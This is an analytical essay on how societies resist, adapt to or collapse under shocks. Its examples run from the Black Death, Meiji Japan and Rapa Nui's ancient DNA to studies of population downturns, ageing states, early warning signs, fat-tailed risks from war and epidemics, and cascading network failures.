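Chemical traces in teeth can show whether a person grew up near where they were buried, and a matching rise in population elsewhere would point to migration. The growth of the northern cities is evidence of migration, but some of the people who left the south may have gone somewhere else.

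For those who moved, leaving may have been a successful adaptation. *Ancient Lowland Maya neighborhoods* describes later Maya centres as populous and more collectively governed than the old kingdoms. These later centres did not restore divine kingship on the old scale even after the droughts ended, so the change looks like a phase shift. The long decline fits the view that resilience wears away, but the southern cities failed one at a time over about two centuries, not in a single sudden break.

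### The Black Death

Most European states survived the plague that reached Europe in 1347, although it killed a third or more of the continent's people within about five years. Nobody understood its cause or had time to prepare. If a simple version of either pessimistic view were right, most of these states should have been destroyed, because the plague was very fast and struck a crowded continent that had already suffered a great famine in 1315–1317. But the English government issued wage controls in 1349, while people were still dying, and Parliament strengthened them in 1351. By 1356 the English and French were fighting major battles again.

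The kind of damage mattered more than its size. Plague killed people but left fields, tools, mills and animals intact. Suppose a village has 100 families and 1,000 acres, and 40 families die. The other 60 can give up the worst 300 acres and still have nearly 12 acres each of the better land, up from 10 acres of mixed land. The total harvest shrinks, but each family has more to eat. Villages also grew most of their own food, so the loss of one did not starve the next. By contrast, a drought like the one that hit the Hittites at first leaves people alive but destroys their food.

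The plague may have done more lasting harm where farming relied on shared infrastructure. In Egypt, villagers had to dredge the canals regularly, and some historians think the loss of labour damaged irrigation for generations.

The plague's death toll varied more than older accounts suggest. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe* reports on pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 present-day countries. If half the farmers in a region died, grain pollen should fall and wild plants and trees should spread. This happened in some of the 21 regions studied, but in others the plague had little or no visible effect. This evidence is indirect, because pollen reflects land use, and newcomers may have quickly taken over the empty farms. Still, part of Europe's resilience may have come from regions that lost fewer people and could send migrants and goods elsewhere.

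Labour was scarce after the Black Death, so survivors could bargain with their landlords. English wages rose in spite of laws against it. The king's men crushed a revolt in 1381, but serfdom had almost disappeared from England by about 1500. It did not return when the population recovered in the following century, even though wages fell again. The change in labour relations therefore outlasted its cause, as in a phase shift. In much of eastern Europe, landlords facing a shortage of workers eventually tightened serfdom instead, so the outcome also depended on the strength of lords, towns and kings.

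The Black Death might count as a collapse by Diamond's definition, since the population fell drastically over a large area and took well over a century to recover, but by the definition based on basic needs it was a catastrophe without a lasting collapse. It gives little support to the first view either, because people survived without foreseeing the danger or finding a remedy. Their societies were highly resistant to this kind of loss. Turchin's supporters can reasonably reply that the plague relieved the overcrowding that had made Europe unstable, but this implies that a worn-down society can survive an extreme shock if the shock happens to reduce the pressure on it.

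### Meiji Japan

In 1853 the United States sent four warships into Edo Bay to demand that Japan open its ports. The country had strictly limited foreign contact for more than two centuries. A shogun, or military ruler, governed in the emperor's name, and about 260 lords ran their own domains with their own samurai. Within five years the shogun's government had signed treaties that limited its control over tariffs and exempted foreigners from Japanese courts.

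In January 1868 samurai from a few powerful domains seized power in the name of the young emperor Meiji, and they won the civil war that followed. In 1871 they abolished the domains and replaced them with prefectures under central control. They introduced conscription and a new land tax in 1873. In 1876 they banned most samurai from carrying swords and ended their stipends. Several groups of samurai rebelled, and the largest rebellion, in 1877, killed more than 10,000 people. But the government still collected taxes, and farmers kept farming. Japan replaced its political order in less than a generation and could still feed and protect most of its people.

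Of the five cases, this one best supports the first view. Japanese officials knew that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–1842, so they had an example of what might happen to them. They also learned from attacks that were painful but survivable. Satsuma and Chōshū, two of the domains that later led the revolution, tried to resist foreigners by force. After Western ships bombarded both domains in 1863 and 1864, their leaders concluded that they needed Western weapons and a stronger state.

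The new rulers also bought off many of the losers. They gave the former lords generous incomes, took over the domains' debts, and exchanged the samurai's stipends for government bonds. They inherited capable officials, widespread literacy and a commercial economy, so they did not have to create everything at once.

Japan's old government, however, did not adapt in time. Its reforms of 1841–1843, before the Americans came, had largely failed. The country survived because other people replaced its rulers. Optimists can count this as adaptation, but it offers little comfort to a government that fears a transition. Japan may also have been lucky that the American Civil War distracted the United States from 1861 to 1865.

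When Japan regained control of its courts and tariffs, it did not restore the domains. The new order's army, schools and tax offices kept it going after the original pressure had eased. Meiji Japan therefore meets the test for a phase shift, and it shows that one can happen very fast without a collapse.

### Rapa Nui and the dispute between Diamond and his critics

Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) presents the small island of Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, as a warning for the whole world. Polynesian settlers reached it by about 1250 and carved hundreds of giant stone statues. In Diamond's account, they cut down the island's forest, partly to move the statues, which left them without wood for canoes and exposed their soil to erosion. Hunger then led to war and even cannibalism, and the population crashed in the 1600s. He thought the islanders had destroyed themselves, without outsiders causing it,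 and that humanity might do the same.

Many archaeologists and anthropologists objected to Diamond's account. Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee collected their replies in *Questioning Collapse* (2010). The contributors argued that Diamond blamed past peoples for disasters that often had outside causes, and that he treated political change as the end of a society. They pointed out that millions of Maya are alive today. In the chapter on Rapa Nui, Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo argued that rats helped destroy the forest by eating palm seeds, and that the real disaster came after Europeans arrived.

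Ancient DNA has since made it possible to test whether the population crashed before European contact. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the DNA of 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. Most were probably born around 1800. After a population crash, everyone descends from the few survivors, so certain combinations of genetic variants become unusually common in later generations. If the population had crashed in the 1600s, these islanders would have inherited this pattern from ancestors only a few generations back.

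The researchers simulated many possible histories and compared the resulting genomes with the real ones. The best match was a small founding population that grew slowly, with no later crash. Histories in which half or more of the islanders died in the 1600s fitted poorly, and Diamond's version needs a much larger loss. Early European visitors estimated the population at 1,500 to 3,000, so if it had once been 15,000, it had fallen by 80 to 90 per cent. A second, less sensitive genetic test also ruled out a loss of 80 per cent or more. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* reached a similar conclusion from archaeological dates and environmental records.

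The islanders did suffer a collapse later. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders took about a third of them, and smallpox then killed most of the rest. The population fell to about 110, roughly 96 per cent below the higher of the early estimates.

The DNA evidence cannot rule out a smaller crash in which, say, a quarter of the people died. It also cannot show how many people lived on the island at any one time, because the method estimates the number who passed on their genes. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues add that their results concern only population, not environmental damage. The forest did disappear, and with it the timber for large canoes. Diamond may therefore have been right about the deforestation but wrong about what followed. This undermines the moral he drew, because people can apparently ruin much of an island's environment and still find ways to live there.

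Diamond had a fair answer to his critics on other cases. In a 2010 review of their book, he argued that it makes little sense to call a society resilient if most of its people vanish, or if it loses writing and government for centuries. Greece after 1200 BCE fits this description. A researcher determined to find continuity will always find some, but descendants and a surviving language don't rule out enormous suffering.

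People who expect collapse may treat every layer of ash as a burnt city, as many did before Millek checked, or read a small population as the remnant of a large one, while people who expect resilience may count any survival as success. The best protection against both errors is to decide in advance what evidence would count, and to measure deaths, hunger and loss of government separately. Researchers did this for population on Rapa Nui, and Diamond's critics turned out to be right.

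### What cases can and cannot establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that something is possible. The collapse of the Greek palaces shows that a literate society can lose writing altogether, and the Black Death shows that states can survive the death of a third of their people.

Cases can also show how an outcome came about, if records of the intermediate steps survive. The Roman law of 444 is good evidence for the loop between lost provinces and unpaid soldiers, because the government itself described the shortage. A mechanism found in one society applies to another only if the same conditions hold there. Medieval villages coped with mass death partly because they grew their own food, so their survival is weak evidence about a city that relies on distant farms.

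Evidence can sometimes rule out a proposed cause of a collapse even when the true cause remains unknown. Scholars once blamed the fall of the Greek palaces on invading Greeks from the north. In 1952 Michael Ventris deciphered the palaces' clay tablets and found that they were written in Greek, so Greeks were already there before the palaces fell. Others blamed an eruption of the Icelandic volcano Hekla, but Devereaux notes that even the earliest proposed date for the eruption, 1159 BCE, is decades after the palaces fell.

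Cases cannot show how often a shock leads to collapse, because lists of famous collapses leave out the states that survived, just as lists of averted disasters leave out the failures. If 100 ancient states each suffered a three-year drought and five collapsed, a historian who studied only those five might conclude that such droughts are usually fatal. The Hittite drought of 1494–1492 is a rare example of one that a state survived, and researchers found it only because they examined seven centuries of tree rings, not just those from the years around the collapse.

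The five cases here have the same problem, because they were chosen for their fame. At least one fits each view, but that does not mean the three kinds of outcome are equally common. To estimate how common each is, researchers would have to list societies without regard to how they ended, then count how many suffered each kind of shock and how many of those survived.

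## What comparisons across many societies show

Several teams have tried to avoid the bias of studying only famous cases by measuring many societies in the same way. Two of their main results seem to conflict. Populations that suffered more frequent setbacks coped with them better, perhaps because people learned from experience, but states became more likely to end as they grew older, perhaps because they weakened over time. Both results could be true, because a region's population can outlast many states. They also depend on how the researchers chose and measured their cases.

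### Population downturns over 30,000 years

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, over 30,000 years. There were no censuses of these populations, so the researchers estimated population changes from radiocarbon dates. More people leave behind more charcoal, bone and seeds, so a century with many dated remains probably had more people than a century with few. The team collected over 40,000 dates, according to the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *Frequent Disturbances Increased the Resilience of Past Populations* (2024).

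For each region they fitted a curve of steady growth and simulated 1,000 sets of dates from it. They recorded a downturn whenever the real dates fell below the range expected from the simulations. They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. A population that was still growing, but far more slowly than the curve, could also count as in a downturn.

They gave each downturn two scores. Let b be the population index at the start, x its lowest value and e its value at the end. The vertical bars mean the size of a difference, regardless of its direction.

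resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (b + |b − x|)

recovery = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Riris and colleagues call the second score resilience, but it measures only how close a population came back to its old level. Suppose the index falls from 100 to 60, then rises to 90. The fall is 40, so resistance is 1 − 80/140, or 0.43. The remaining gap is 10, so recovery is 80/50 − 1, or 0.60. The table shows some other outcomes for a population that starts at 100.

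| Lowest value | Value at the end | Resistance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 60 | 90 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 100 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 110 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 150 | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| 90 | 95 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

The fourth and fifth rows show a flaw in the recovery score. A population that ends above its starting level loses points, and if it overshoots by more than it fell, its score is negative. This happened in 11 downturns in central China, Korea and the Caribbean, so some of the best recoveries in the sample have some of the worst scores.

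In about a third of the downturns, the index fell by more than half. Most of them (86 per cent) ended below the starting level, often because another downturn interrupted the recovery, but 40 per cent ended at nine-tenths of that level or higher. The type of cause made no significant difference to how far the index fell or recovered.

Populations that had more frequent downturns showed higher resistance and better recovery. Frequency accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in resistance (η² = 0.46) and 29 per cent in recovery (η² = 0.29). Farmers and herders had downturns more often than people who lived from the sea or mixed farming with wild foods. Riris and colleagues suggest that farming made people more vulnerable, but that repeated exposure also made them better at coping.

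Riris offers two explanations for the pattern. People may have learned from each disturbance and prepared for the next. Or groups that already had useful tools and customs may have survived while others did not, which would leave hardier groups even if nobody had learned anything. The radiocarbon dates fit both explanations equally well.

A third possibility is that nobody became hardier. The dates show how far a population fell but not how severe the shock was, and 65 of the 154 downturns have no clear evidence of a cause. Mild floods are more common than catastrophic ones. A region with a mild flood every generation will have many shallow downturns, while a region with one severe drought in a thousand years will have a single deep one, even if their people are equally resilient.

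The way Riris and colleagues measured frequency is a more serious problem. They took each downturn's place in its region's sequence and divided it by that downturn's own length. A region's fourth downturn therefore has a frequency of 100 per thousand years if it lasts 40 years (4/40), but only 10 if it lasts 400. This gives short downturns high frequencies, and a downturn is likely to be short if the population did not fall far or recovered quickly. Some of the association may come from this arithmetic.

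The published figures suggest the effect is large. One South African region had 17 downturns in 9,950 years, a true rate of about 1.7 per thousand years. Riris and colleagues report frequency as a logarithm, and the region's median of 2.41 corresponds to at least 11 per thousand years, whether the logarithm is natural or base 10. A cleaner test would count the downturns a population had suffered in, say, the thousand years before each new one.

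The study also left out regions where earlier researchers had found no downturns. If people in some of these regions had met few shocks and resisted them well, they would be evidence against the idea that resilience comes from practice. The study shows that many prehistoric populations recovered from long declines, but it is weak evidence that frequent shocks made them more resilient.

It also provides little evidence about fast disruption. The team measured pace as the share of a downturn that passed before its lowest point, so a fall that takes 10 years of a 20-year downturn has the same pace as one that takes 500 years of a 1,000-year downturn. This measure dropped out of their final models. They also ignored downturns of ten years or less, because these could easily be statistical accidents.

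### Whether states grow fragile with age

If states lose resilience over time, their risk of ending should rise with age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), a study led by Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and co-authored by Luke Kemp, tested for this using survival analysis, a method from medicine and engineering. Researchers take all the states that reached a certain age, calculate what share ended soon afterwards, and repeat this for other ages. If the risk does not depend on age, the share stays the same.

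Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* reports that researchers analysed 324 premodern states and found that the risk of ending rose steeply over the first two centuries and then levelled off. A few states have lasted for millennia, whereas hardly anyone lives past 100, because a person's risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that the researchers found the same pattern among states in a second database, Seshat, which covers 291 polities.

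An earlier analysis of 42 ancient empires found no evidence that they became more likely to end as they aged. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, points out that the analysis left out every empire after 600 CE and some before. With so few cases, it could also have missed a moderate rise in risk with age.

In these data, the end of a state is not always a collapse. Kemp compiled the main database from surveys of empires, an encyclopedia and other sources, and used the dates that experts usually give. Some of these dates mark the ruin of a whole society, but others mark a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne or a constitutional change, such as Rome's from republic to empire. By this standard, the fall of Japan's shogun in 1868 would count as the end of a state, although Japan did not collapse.

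Kemp also left out 30 polities because their dates were too uncertain or because they might not have been states. They include the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui, so the database omits some of the collapses that people discuss most. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) describes a stricter version that counts only a loss of independence for more than 25 years. This excludes palace coups but still counts a conquest after which peasants lived much as before under a foreign king.

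States missing from the data could also create a false appearance of ageing. In *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, Wand (2024) warns that historical databases are more likely to include long-lived states than short-lived ones and proposes a statistical method to allow for this.

Suppose 1,000 states each have a constant 0.5 per cent chance of ending every year. About 222 will end within fifty years, and about 172 of the remaining 778 will end in the next fifty, so the risk is 22 per cent in both periods. Now suppose historians have lost all trace of half the states that lasted less than fifty years. Their database will contain 889 states, of which 111 ended in the first fifty years. The risk will seem to rise from 12 per cent to 22 per cent, even though states did not become more likely to end as they got older.

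Gaps in the historical record could explain the whole rise in risk only if historians had missed many states that lasted well over a century. They are less likely to have missed those than states that lasted twenty years, so some of the rise is probably real. The levelling off is harder to interpret. If some states are frail from the start, they will tend to end first and leave the sturdier ones behind. The average risk could then stop rising even while each surviving state was still becoming more fragile.

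The study does give the third view some support that famous cases could not. It suggests that many states became easier to overthrow, conquer or break up during their first two centuries, but it doesn't show why. It is only indirect evidence about collapse in the basic-needs sense, because a state may lose the loyalty of its generals long before its people become unable to feed themselves.

### How past crises ended

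*Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of historical crises that could eventually provide figures for how often societies in serious trouble reform themselves, fight civil wars or collapse. The database builds on the work of Turchin, one of the co-authors. For 169 cases, the researchers checked which of 13 outcomes had occurred, including uprisings, civil war, assassinations, mass death and collapse. Some societies suffered many of these at once, while a few apparently suffered none.

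These comparisons measure the severity of a crisis by counting its outcomes. The count is a reasonable way to rank crises, but it cannot show how often they ended in collapse. A country that had an uprising, an assassination and a civil war scores three, and so does a country that had mass death and a civil war and broke apart.

*Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* roughly ranks the outcomes of crises of the kind Turchin's theory describes. Revolution or civil war is the most frequent outcome, and successful reform is the exception. We can't infer the odds of collapse from this ranking, because a country can often still feed itself after a civil war. Successful reform may also be more common than it seems, because if a government lowers taxes and opens its granaries early enough, a drought may never become a crisis that historians would add to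 a database.

Similar shocks led to very different outcomes. Hoyer and colleagues compare England and France, which both suffered cold weather, failed harvests and epidemics in the seventeenth century. Both had political upheavals in the 1640s and 1650s. But France had a series of revolutions between 1789 and 1870, when the climate had improved, while England had less violent unrest and a number of reforms in the same period. Severe drought did not destroy Ptolemaic Egypt, Mughal India or Japan under the Ashikaga shoguns, although Hoyer and colleagues suspect that repeated droughts may have weakened the Mughal and Ashikaga states before they fell.

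Their explanation is Turchin's theory that social pressures build up before a crisis, which supports the view that resilience wears away. The theory fits the comparison between England and France well enough, but *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of research in this field, describes it and the Seshat database as parts of one programme, with the database built to test the theory. A researcher who knows that France had a revolution may easily see high pressure in the decades before it. To rule this out, someone who did not know the outcomes, or at least had no stake in the theory, would have to score the pressures. Hoyer and colleagues say work on measuring the strength of these effects is still under way.

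### Warning signs before past collapses

Wider swings and a closer resemblance between consecutive measurements are signs of critical slowing down. If past societies showed these signs before they failed, that would be evidence that they had lost resilience before the final shock.

Sean Downey and two colleagues looked for the signs among the early farmers of Europe, again using radiocarbon dates to measure population. Earlier research had already found a pattern of boom and bust in these populations (Downey and Haas, 2017, *Early warning signals of demographic collapse detected in a meta-database*). The signs appeared before the bust in seven of nine regions. According to *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016), the team also looked for the signs first, then checked whether a collapse followed, and found them remarkably accurate.

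This test has the same weakness as many other tests of these signs, because the team used populations already known for booms and busts. To find the rate of false alarms, researchers would need to test the signs on many populations that never crashed.

The timing was also vague. IFLScience's *warning signs detected for collapse of ancient populations* gives the example of the area around Paris, where the population grew for more than 1,200 years and then crashed about 6,225 years ago. Downey found warning signs there from about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago, which were nearly 600 years and about 75 years before the crash.

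The Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest left much better data. They built with timber, and tree rings can show the exact year a tree was felled. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) uses yearly counts of felled trees from about 500 to 1300 CE. Building slumped five times, and around most of these slumps people also left their villages and changed their architecture and pottery.

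The researchers removed the long-term trend from the counts, then measured how closely each year's count resembled the previous year's within a moving window, usually of 60 years. The resemblance increased before four of the five slumps, and the counts also varied more. To check that this was not luck, they shuffled the data into 1,000 artificial series for each period, keeping the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations. They put the probability of such a pattern arising by chance at 0.0038.

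Poor weather cannot explain the slumps by itself. The tree rings also show how much of the area was suitable for growing maize each year, and every period had bad years that did not lead to collapse. Two periods did end in bad years, but the same people had survived worse. Violence, however, rose towards the end of three periods. This is some of the best evidence for the view that resilience wears away before a collapse, because it comes from yearly records of both the climate and people's behaviour.

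It still depends on the assumption that tree felling reflects how people felt about their society, and Scheffer and colleagues picked the start of each slump by eye. Other researchers rarely have such good records. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, another study of the American Southwest, covered more than 2,500 dwellings but only a few time periods.

The signs were erratic before the most important of the five slumps, which was the most complete break in the whole record. In the late thirteenth century, all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners area, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico now meet. The period was short, so Scheffer and colleagues had to use a 20-year window, and noise could have hidden a real trend. But they think the cause was different this time, and they point to a severe turn in the climate and pressure from outside. If they are right, the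 signs preceded only the four slumps after which people still lived in the region.

### From many societies to one

The farmers who left the Four Corners moved south and southeast, where other people already lived. Most societies in these studies had somewhere to flee to, or neighbours who could send food and settlers, but a society that covers the whole world has neither.

Migration particularly complicates the radiocarbon results, because they don't show whether a population recovered through migration or births. If a region's population falls from 100 to 60, migrants could bring it back to 90 within ten years. Without migration, growth of 0.5 per cent a year would take about 81 years to do the same. Some of the recoveries that Riris and colleagues measured may therefore have depended on migration from elsewhere, which would be missing after a worldwide breakdown.

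Riris's two explanations also have different implications for a single global society. If people learn from setbacks, a world that has come through several pandemics should handle the next one better. But if resilience grew because hardier groups replaced fragile ones that failed, the process needs many groups, and a single global society would have no others to replace it if it failed.

Societies can learn to cope with one danger in ways that make them more vulnerable to another. Riris and colleagues mention the Norse settlers of Greenland, who came to rely on a narrow diet of seafood. This protected them when crops failed but left them more exposed to long-term cooling.

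Global society has some advantages over premodern states. Many of those states were conquered by a neighbour, and global society has no neighbours. The finding that risk rose with age is hard to apply, because nobody knows how old global society is. If it began with the steamship and the telegraph, it is nearing the age at which the risk for premodern states levelled off, but if it began in 1945, most of the rise is still ahead. Data on premodern states can't show which date is right, or whether the pattern applies at all.

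A deeper problem with using the past to estimate the chance of extinction is that every historian will find that humanity has survived so far, however dangerous its history was.

Suppose there are 1,000 Earth-like planets. On half of them, people face a 1 per cent chance of extinction each century, and on the other half the chance is 0.01 per cent. After 100 centuries, people will survive on about 183 of the dangerous planets and 495 of the safe ones, and none of the survivors will have an extinction in their record. About 73 per cent of the inhabited planets are safe ones, so a survivor might conclude that hers probably is too. Philosophers disagree about whether she may treat her own survival as evidence in this way. Even if she may, ten thousand years of survival have raised her confidence that her planet is safe only from 50 to 73 per cent, despite the hundredfold difference in risk.

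Records that would exist whether or not people had survived can help. Craters on the Moon, for example, show how often large asteroids have struck this part of the solar system. No such record exists for wars or epidemics. The regional collapses in these databases are the nearest substitute, and almost all of them happened while most of the world was unaffected.

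## Extreme shocks in a connected world

Governments usually prepare for disasters somewhat worse than the ones people remember. How well this works depends on how large rare shocks are and whether links between countries spread or absorb the damage.

### Thin tails and fat tails

Suppose a country can withstand any shock up to size 5, on a scale where the average shock is 1. If shock sizes follow an exponential distribution, the chance that a shock exceeds size x is e^(−x), which is about 1 in 150 when x is 5. Raising the limit to 10 lowers the chance by more than 99 per cent, to about 1 in 22,000.

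If the distribution has a fat tail, the same effort reduces the risk much less. Suppose shocks follow a power law, in which the chance of a shock larger than x is proportional to x^(−1.2). Doubling the limit then multiplies the chance of a shock that exceeds it by 2^(−1.2), or about 0.435, a cut of only about 56 per cent.

The shocks that exceed the limit of 10 are also larger under the power law. Their average size is 60, although half of them are smaller than 18, whereas the average under the exponential distribution is 11. Two narrow failures of a country's defences are therefore a poor guide to how badly they will fail the third time.

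If the exponent is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, and the average of past events keeps jumping as record-breaking events occur. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates power laws by imagining that Americans' heights followed one, with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring them in random order would see long runs of tiny people and might conclude that giants did not exist.

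### The sizes of wars

In the mid-twentieth century the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson argued that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that new wars begin at a constant average rate. Clauset tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Among those with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the chance that a war exceeds a given size is proportional to that size to the power −0.53, so the chance of exceeding ten times that size is about 30 per cent as high. If the pattern continues, there is a 43 per cent chance each century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

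Large wars have been less frequent since 1945, but this does not yet show that they have become less likely. Clauset counted 19 wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated histories in which the risk never changed, and 62 per cent of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the recent one. He estimates that the recent pattern would have to last about another century to be convincing evidence of a change.

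A longer record gives similar results. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 and found an exponent of about 0.67. Conflicts that killed at least five million people began 93 years apart on average. At that rate, the chance of going sixty years without one is 52 per cent. In a section of *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo says a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically.

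That is slightly too strong. If the true rate had halved, the chance of sixty quiet years would be 72 per cent instead of 52. Someone who began by thinking there was a 50 per cent chance that the rate had halved should raise that to about 58 per cent. The peace is weak evidence of a safer world, which can be combined with other evidence, such as the growth of trade and alliances. Clauset accepts that the risk may have changed, but thinks the change cannot have been dramatic.

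The distribution of war deaths may have a fat tail because wars grow by multiplication. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared battle deaths in each year of a war with those in the year before, using data for 1946–2008. Deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold as to fall tenfold. A war that kills 1,000 people in its first year will kill 100,000 in its third if it escalates tenfold twice, so a war's early death toll is a poor guide to its final one. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. The evidence on wars between states is thin because the data include only 22 of them.

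### The sizes of epidemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but a few enormous epidemics raised the average to 4.9 million. Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail exponent of about 0.62 for the death tolls.

Taken literally, this implies an infinite expected death toll, which is impossible because a disease cannot kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore rescaled the death tolls so that the whole world population corresponded to infinity, fitted a curve to the rescaled data, and converted the results back. Recorded epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths killed 13.9 million people on average, but this method gives an expected toll of 20.1 million. The recorded average is too low because a sample of this size probably misses the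 worst events.

The physicist Álvaro Corral disputes the power law in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020). He fits the same data with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve and the average is always finite. When he simulated epidemics from this distribution, their statistics looked almost the same as the real ones. The power law fitted about as well only for the 21 largest epidemics, and its exponent changed with the cut-off. Cirillo and Taleb's own 95 per cent interval for the exponent is also wide, running from about 0.4 to 1.7. The data therefore do not establish that the average would be infinite without the cap.

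The dispute has limited importance for planning, because under either fit an epidemic that kills more than 1,000 people has roughly a 1 in 60 chance of killing more than 100 million. The chance of more than a billion deaths is about 1 in 260 under Cirillo and Taleb's fit and 1 in 400 under Corral's. Under an exponential distribution with the same average as the historical record, the chance of more than 100 million deaths would be only about 1 in 700 million.

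In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) measured the share of the world's population that an epidemic kills each year. They found an exponent of 0.71 for 1600–1945. The table shows what the four estimates imply for a society that doubles the size of shock it can bear.

| Estimate | Exponent | Cut in the chance of a worse shock |
|---|---|---|
| Clauset, wars between states | 0.53 | 31% |
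| Cirillo and Taleb, epidemics | 0.62 | 35% |
| Cirillo and Taleb, armed conflicts | 0.67 | 37% |
| Marani and colleagues, epidemics | 0.71 | 39% |

But a society can also reduce how often shocks begin. Marani and colleagues found that the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the centuries. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now occurs about once every 400 years, compared with once every 91 years around 1918, because fewer epidemics break out. They warn that environmental change could triple the rate of new diseases and shorten the interval to 127 years.

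These curves become unreliable far beyond the data. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity should occur at least once in 12,000 years, even if a vaccine is ready within a year. To kill half of humanity in a year, a disease would need a death rate nearly 90 times that of 1918. No epidemic in their data came close to that, and the published paper leaves the estimate out. History also contains no engineered pathogens and only one war in which anyone used nuclear weapons. The curves are good evidence that past averages understate the risk, but they can't reliably estimate the odds of extinction.

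### How failures spread between networks

Even a moderate shock can do great damage if one failure causes another. The physicist Sergey Buldyrev and his colleagues modelled two networks that need each other, such as a power grid and the computer servers that control it. The damage spreads in steps:

1. A storm destroys some power stations, and the servers they supplied shut down.
2. Without those servers, the communication network breaks into pieces. Servers outside the largest piece lose contact with it and stop working.
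3. The power stations that relied on them shut down too, which breaks up the grid and cuts off more servers.
4. This continues until the remaining stations and servers can support one another, or until none are left.

Suppose each station has k links to other stations on average, placed at random, and a share p of stations survives the storm. If the grid could run without servers, the share S still working together would satisfy

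S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

A station works if it survives the storm and has at least one link to the working part of the grid. The term e^(−kS) is the chance that it has none. If every station also needs a server, and every server needs that station, the server must have such a link in its own network as well. The bracket therefore appears twice:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

With four links per station, an independent grid shrinks gradually and keeps a large working part until 75 per cent of stations have failed. The coupled grid fails abruptly. If the storm destroys 38 per cent of stations, about 37 per cent of the grid still works once the cascade ends, but if it destroys 39 per cent, almost none of it does. Buldyrev, Parshani and Paul (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, found that a single network needs 1 link per node to hold together at all, while a coupled pair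 needs about 2.45.

They also found that a few very well-connected hubs make a single network more resistant to random failures but make a pair of coupled networks more fragile. A hub may depend on a server with few links in the other network, and fail when that server does.

This model assumes that every station depends on exactly one server, with no backups and no repairs. If enough servers have their own generators, the sudden collapse becomes gradual again. Repair matters even more to whether a society collapses. In September 2003 a cascade blacked out almost all of Italy, but most people had electricity again within a day. A cascade can therefore be very large without causing a lasting loss of basic services.

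### Synchronous failure and polycrisis

The Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon and his colleagues gave a broader account in *Synchronous Failure* (2015). They describe slow stresses building up in several systems at once, such as food, energy and finance. Each system may then change suddenly, much as in the two-state equation. If several change at about the same time, the resulting crises worsen one another, and the combined crisis spreads around the world through trade, finance and communications. Homer-Dixon and his colleagues think this is becoming more likely because the world economy uses more resources, its connections are faster, and people increasingly rely on the same crops, technologies and institutions.

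One of their examples is the food crisis of 2008. Expensive oil raised the cost of growing and moving food and made it more profitable to turn maize into fuel. Grain stocks were already low. When prices rose, India, Vietnam and other rice exporters restricted sales to protect their own people, and the world price of rice roughly tripled within months even though the rice crop had not failed. Riots followed in many countries. But prices fell later that year, so the crisis did not become a phase shift.

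Homer-Dixon and another group of colleagues later defined a polycrisis as entangled crises in several global systems that together do more harm than they would separately. This is hard to test because nobody can observe how much harm each crisis would have done alone. The best evidence comes from individual links, as when traders and officials can show that one country's export ban led another to impose its own.

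### How connections absorb shocks

Trade can also stop a local disaster from becoming a famine. Suppose ten islands each grow 100 units of food and need 80. A storm destroys half of one island's crop, so without trade it has 50 units and people starve. If all ten islands share their food equally, each has 95.

If storms halve the crops of five of the ten islands, equal sharing leaves every island with 75 units, and all ten go hungry. Without trade, the five undamaged islands would still have had plenty. Sharing only the surplus would keep those five safe, but the others would still go short. If every island lost 30 per cent of its crop, trade could not help at all. Connection therefore protects well against local shocks but poorly against worldwide ones.

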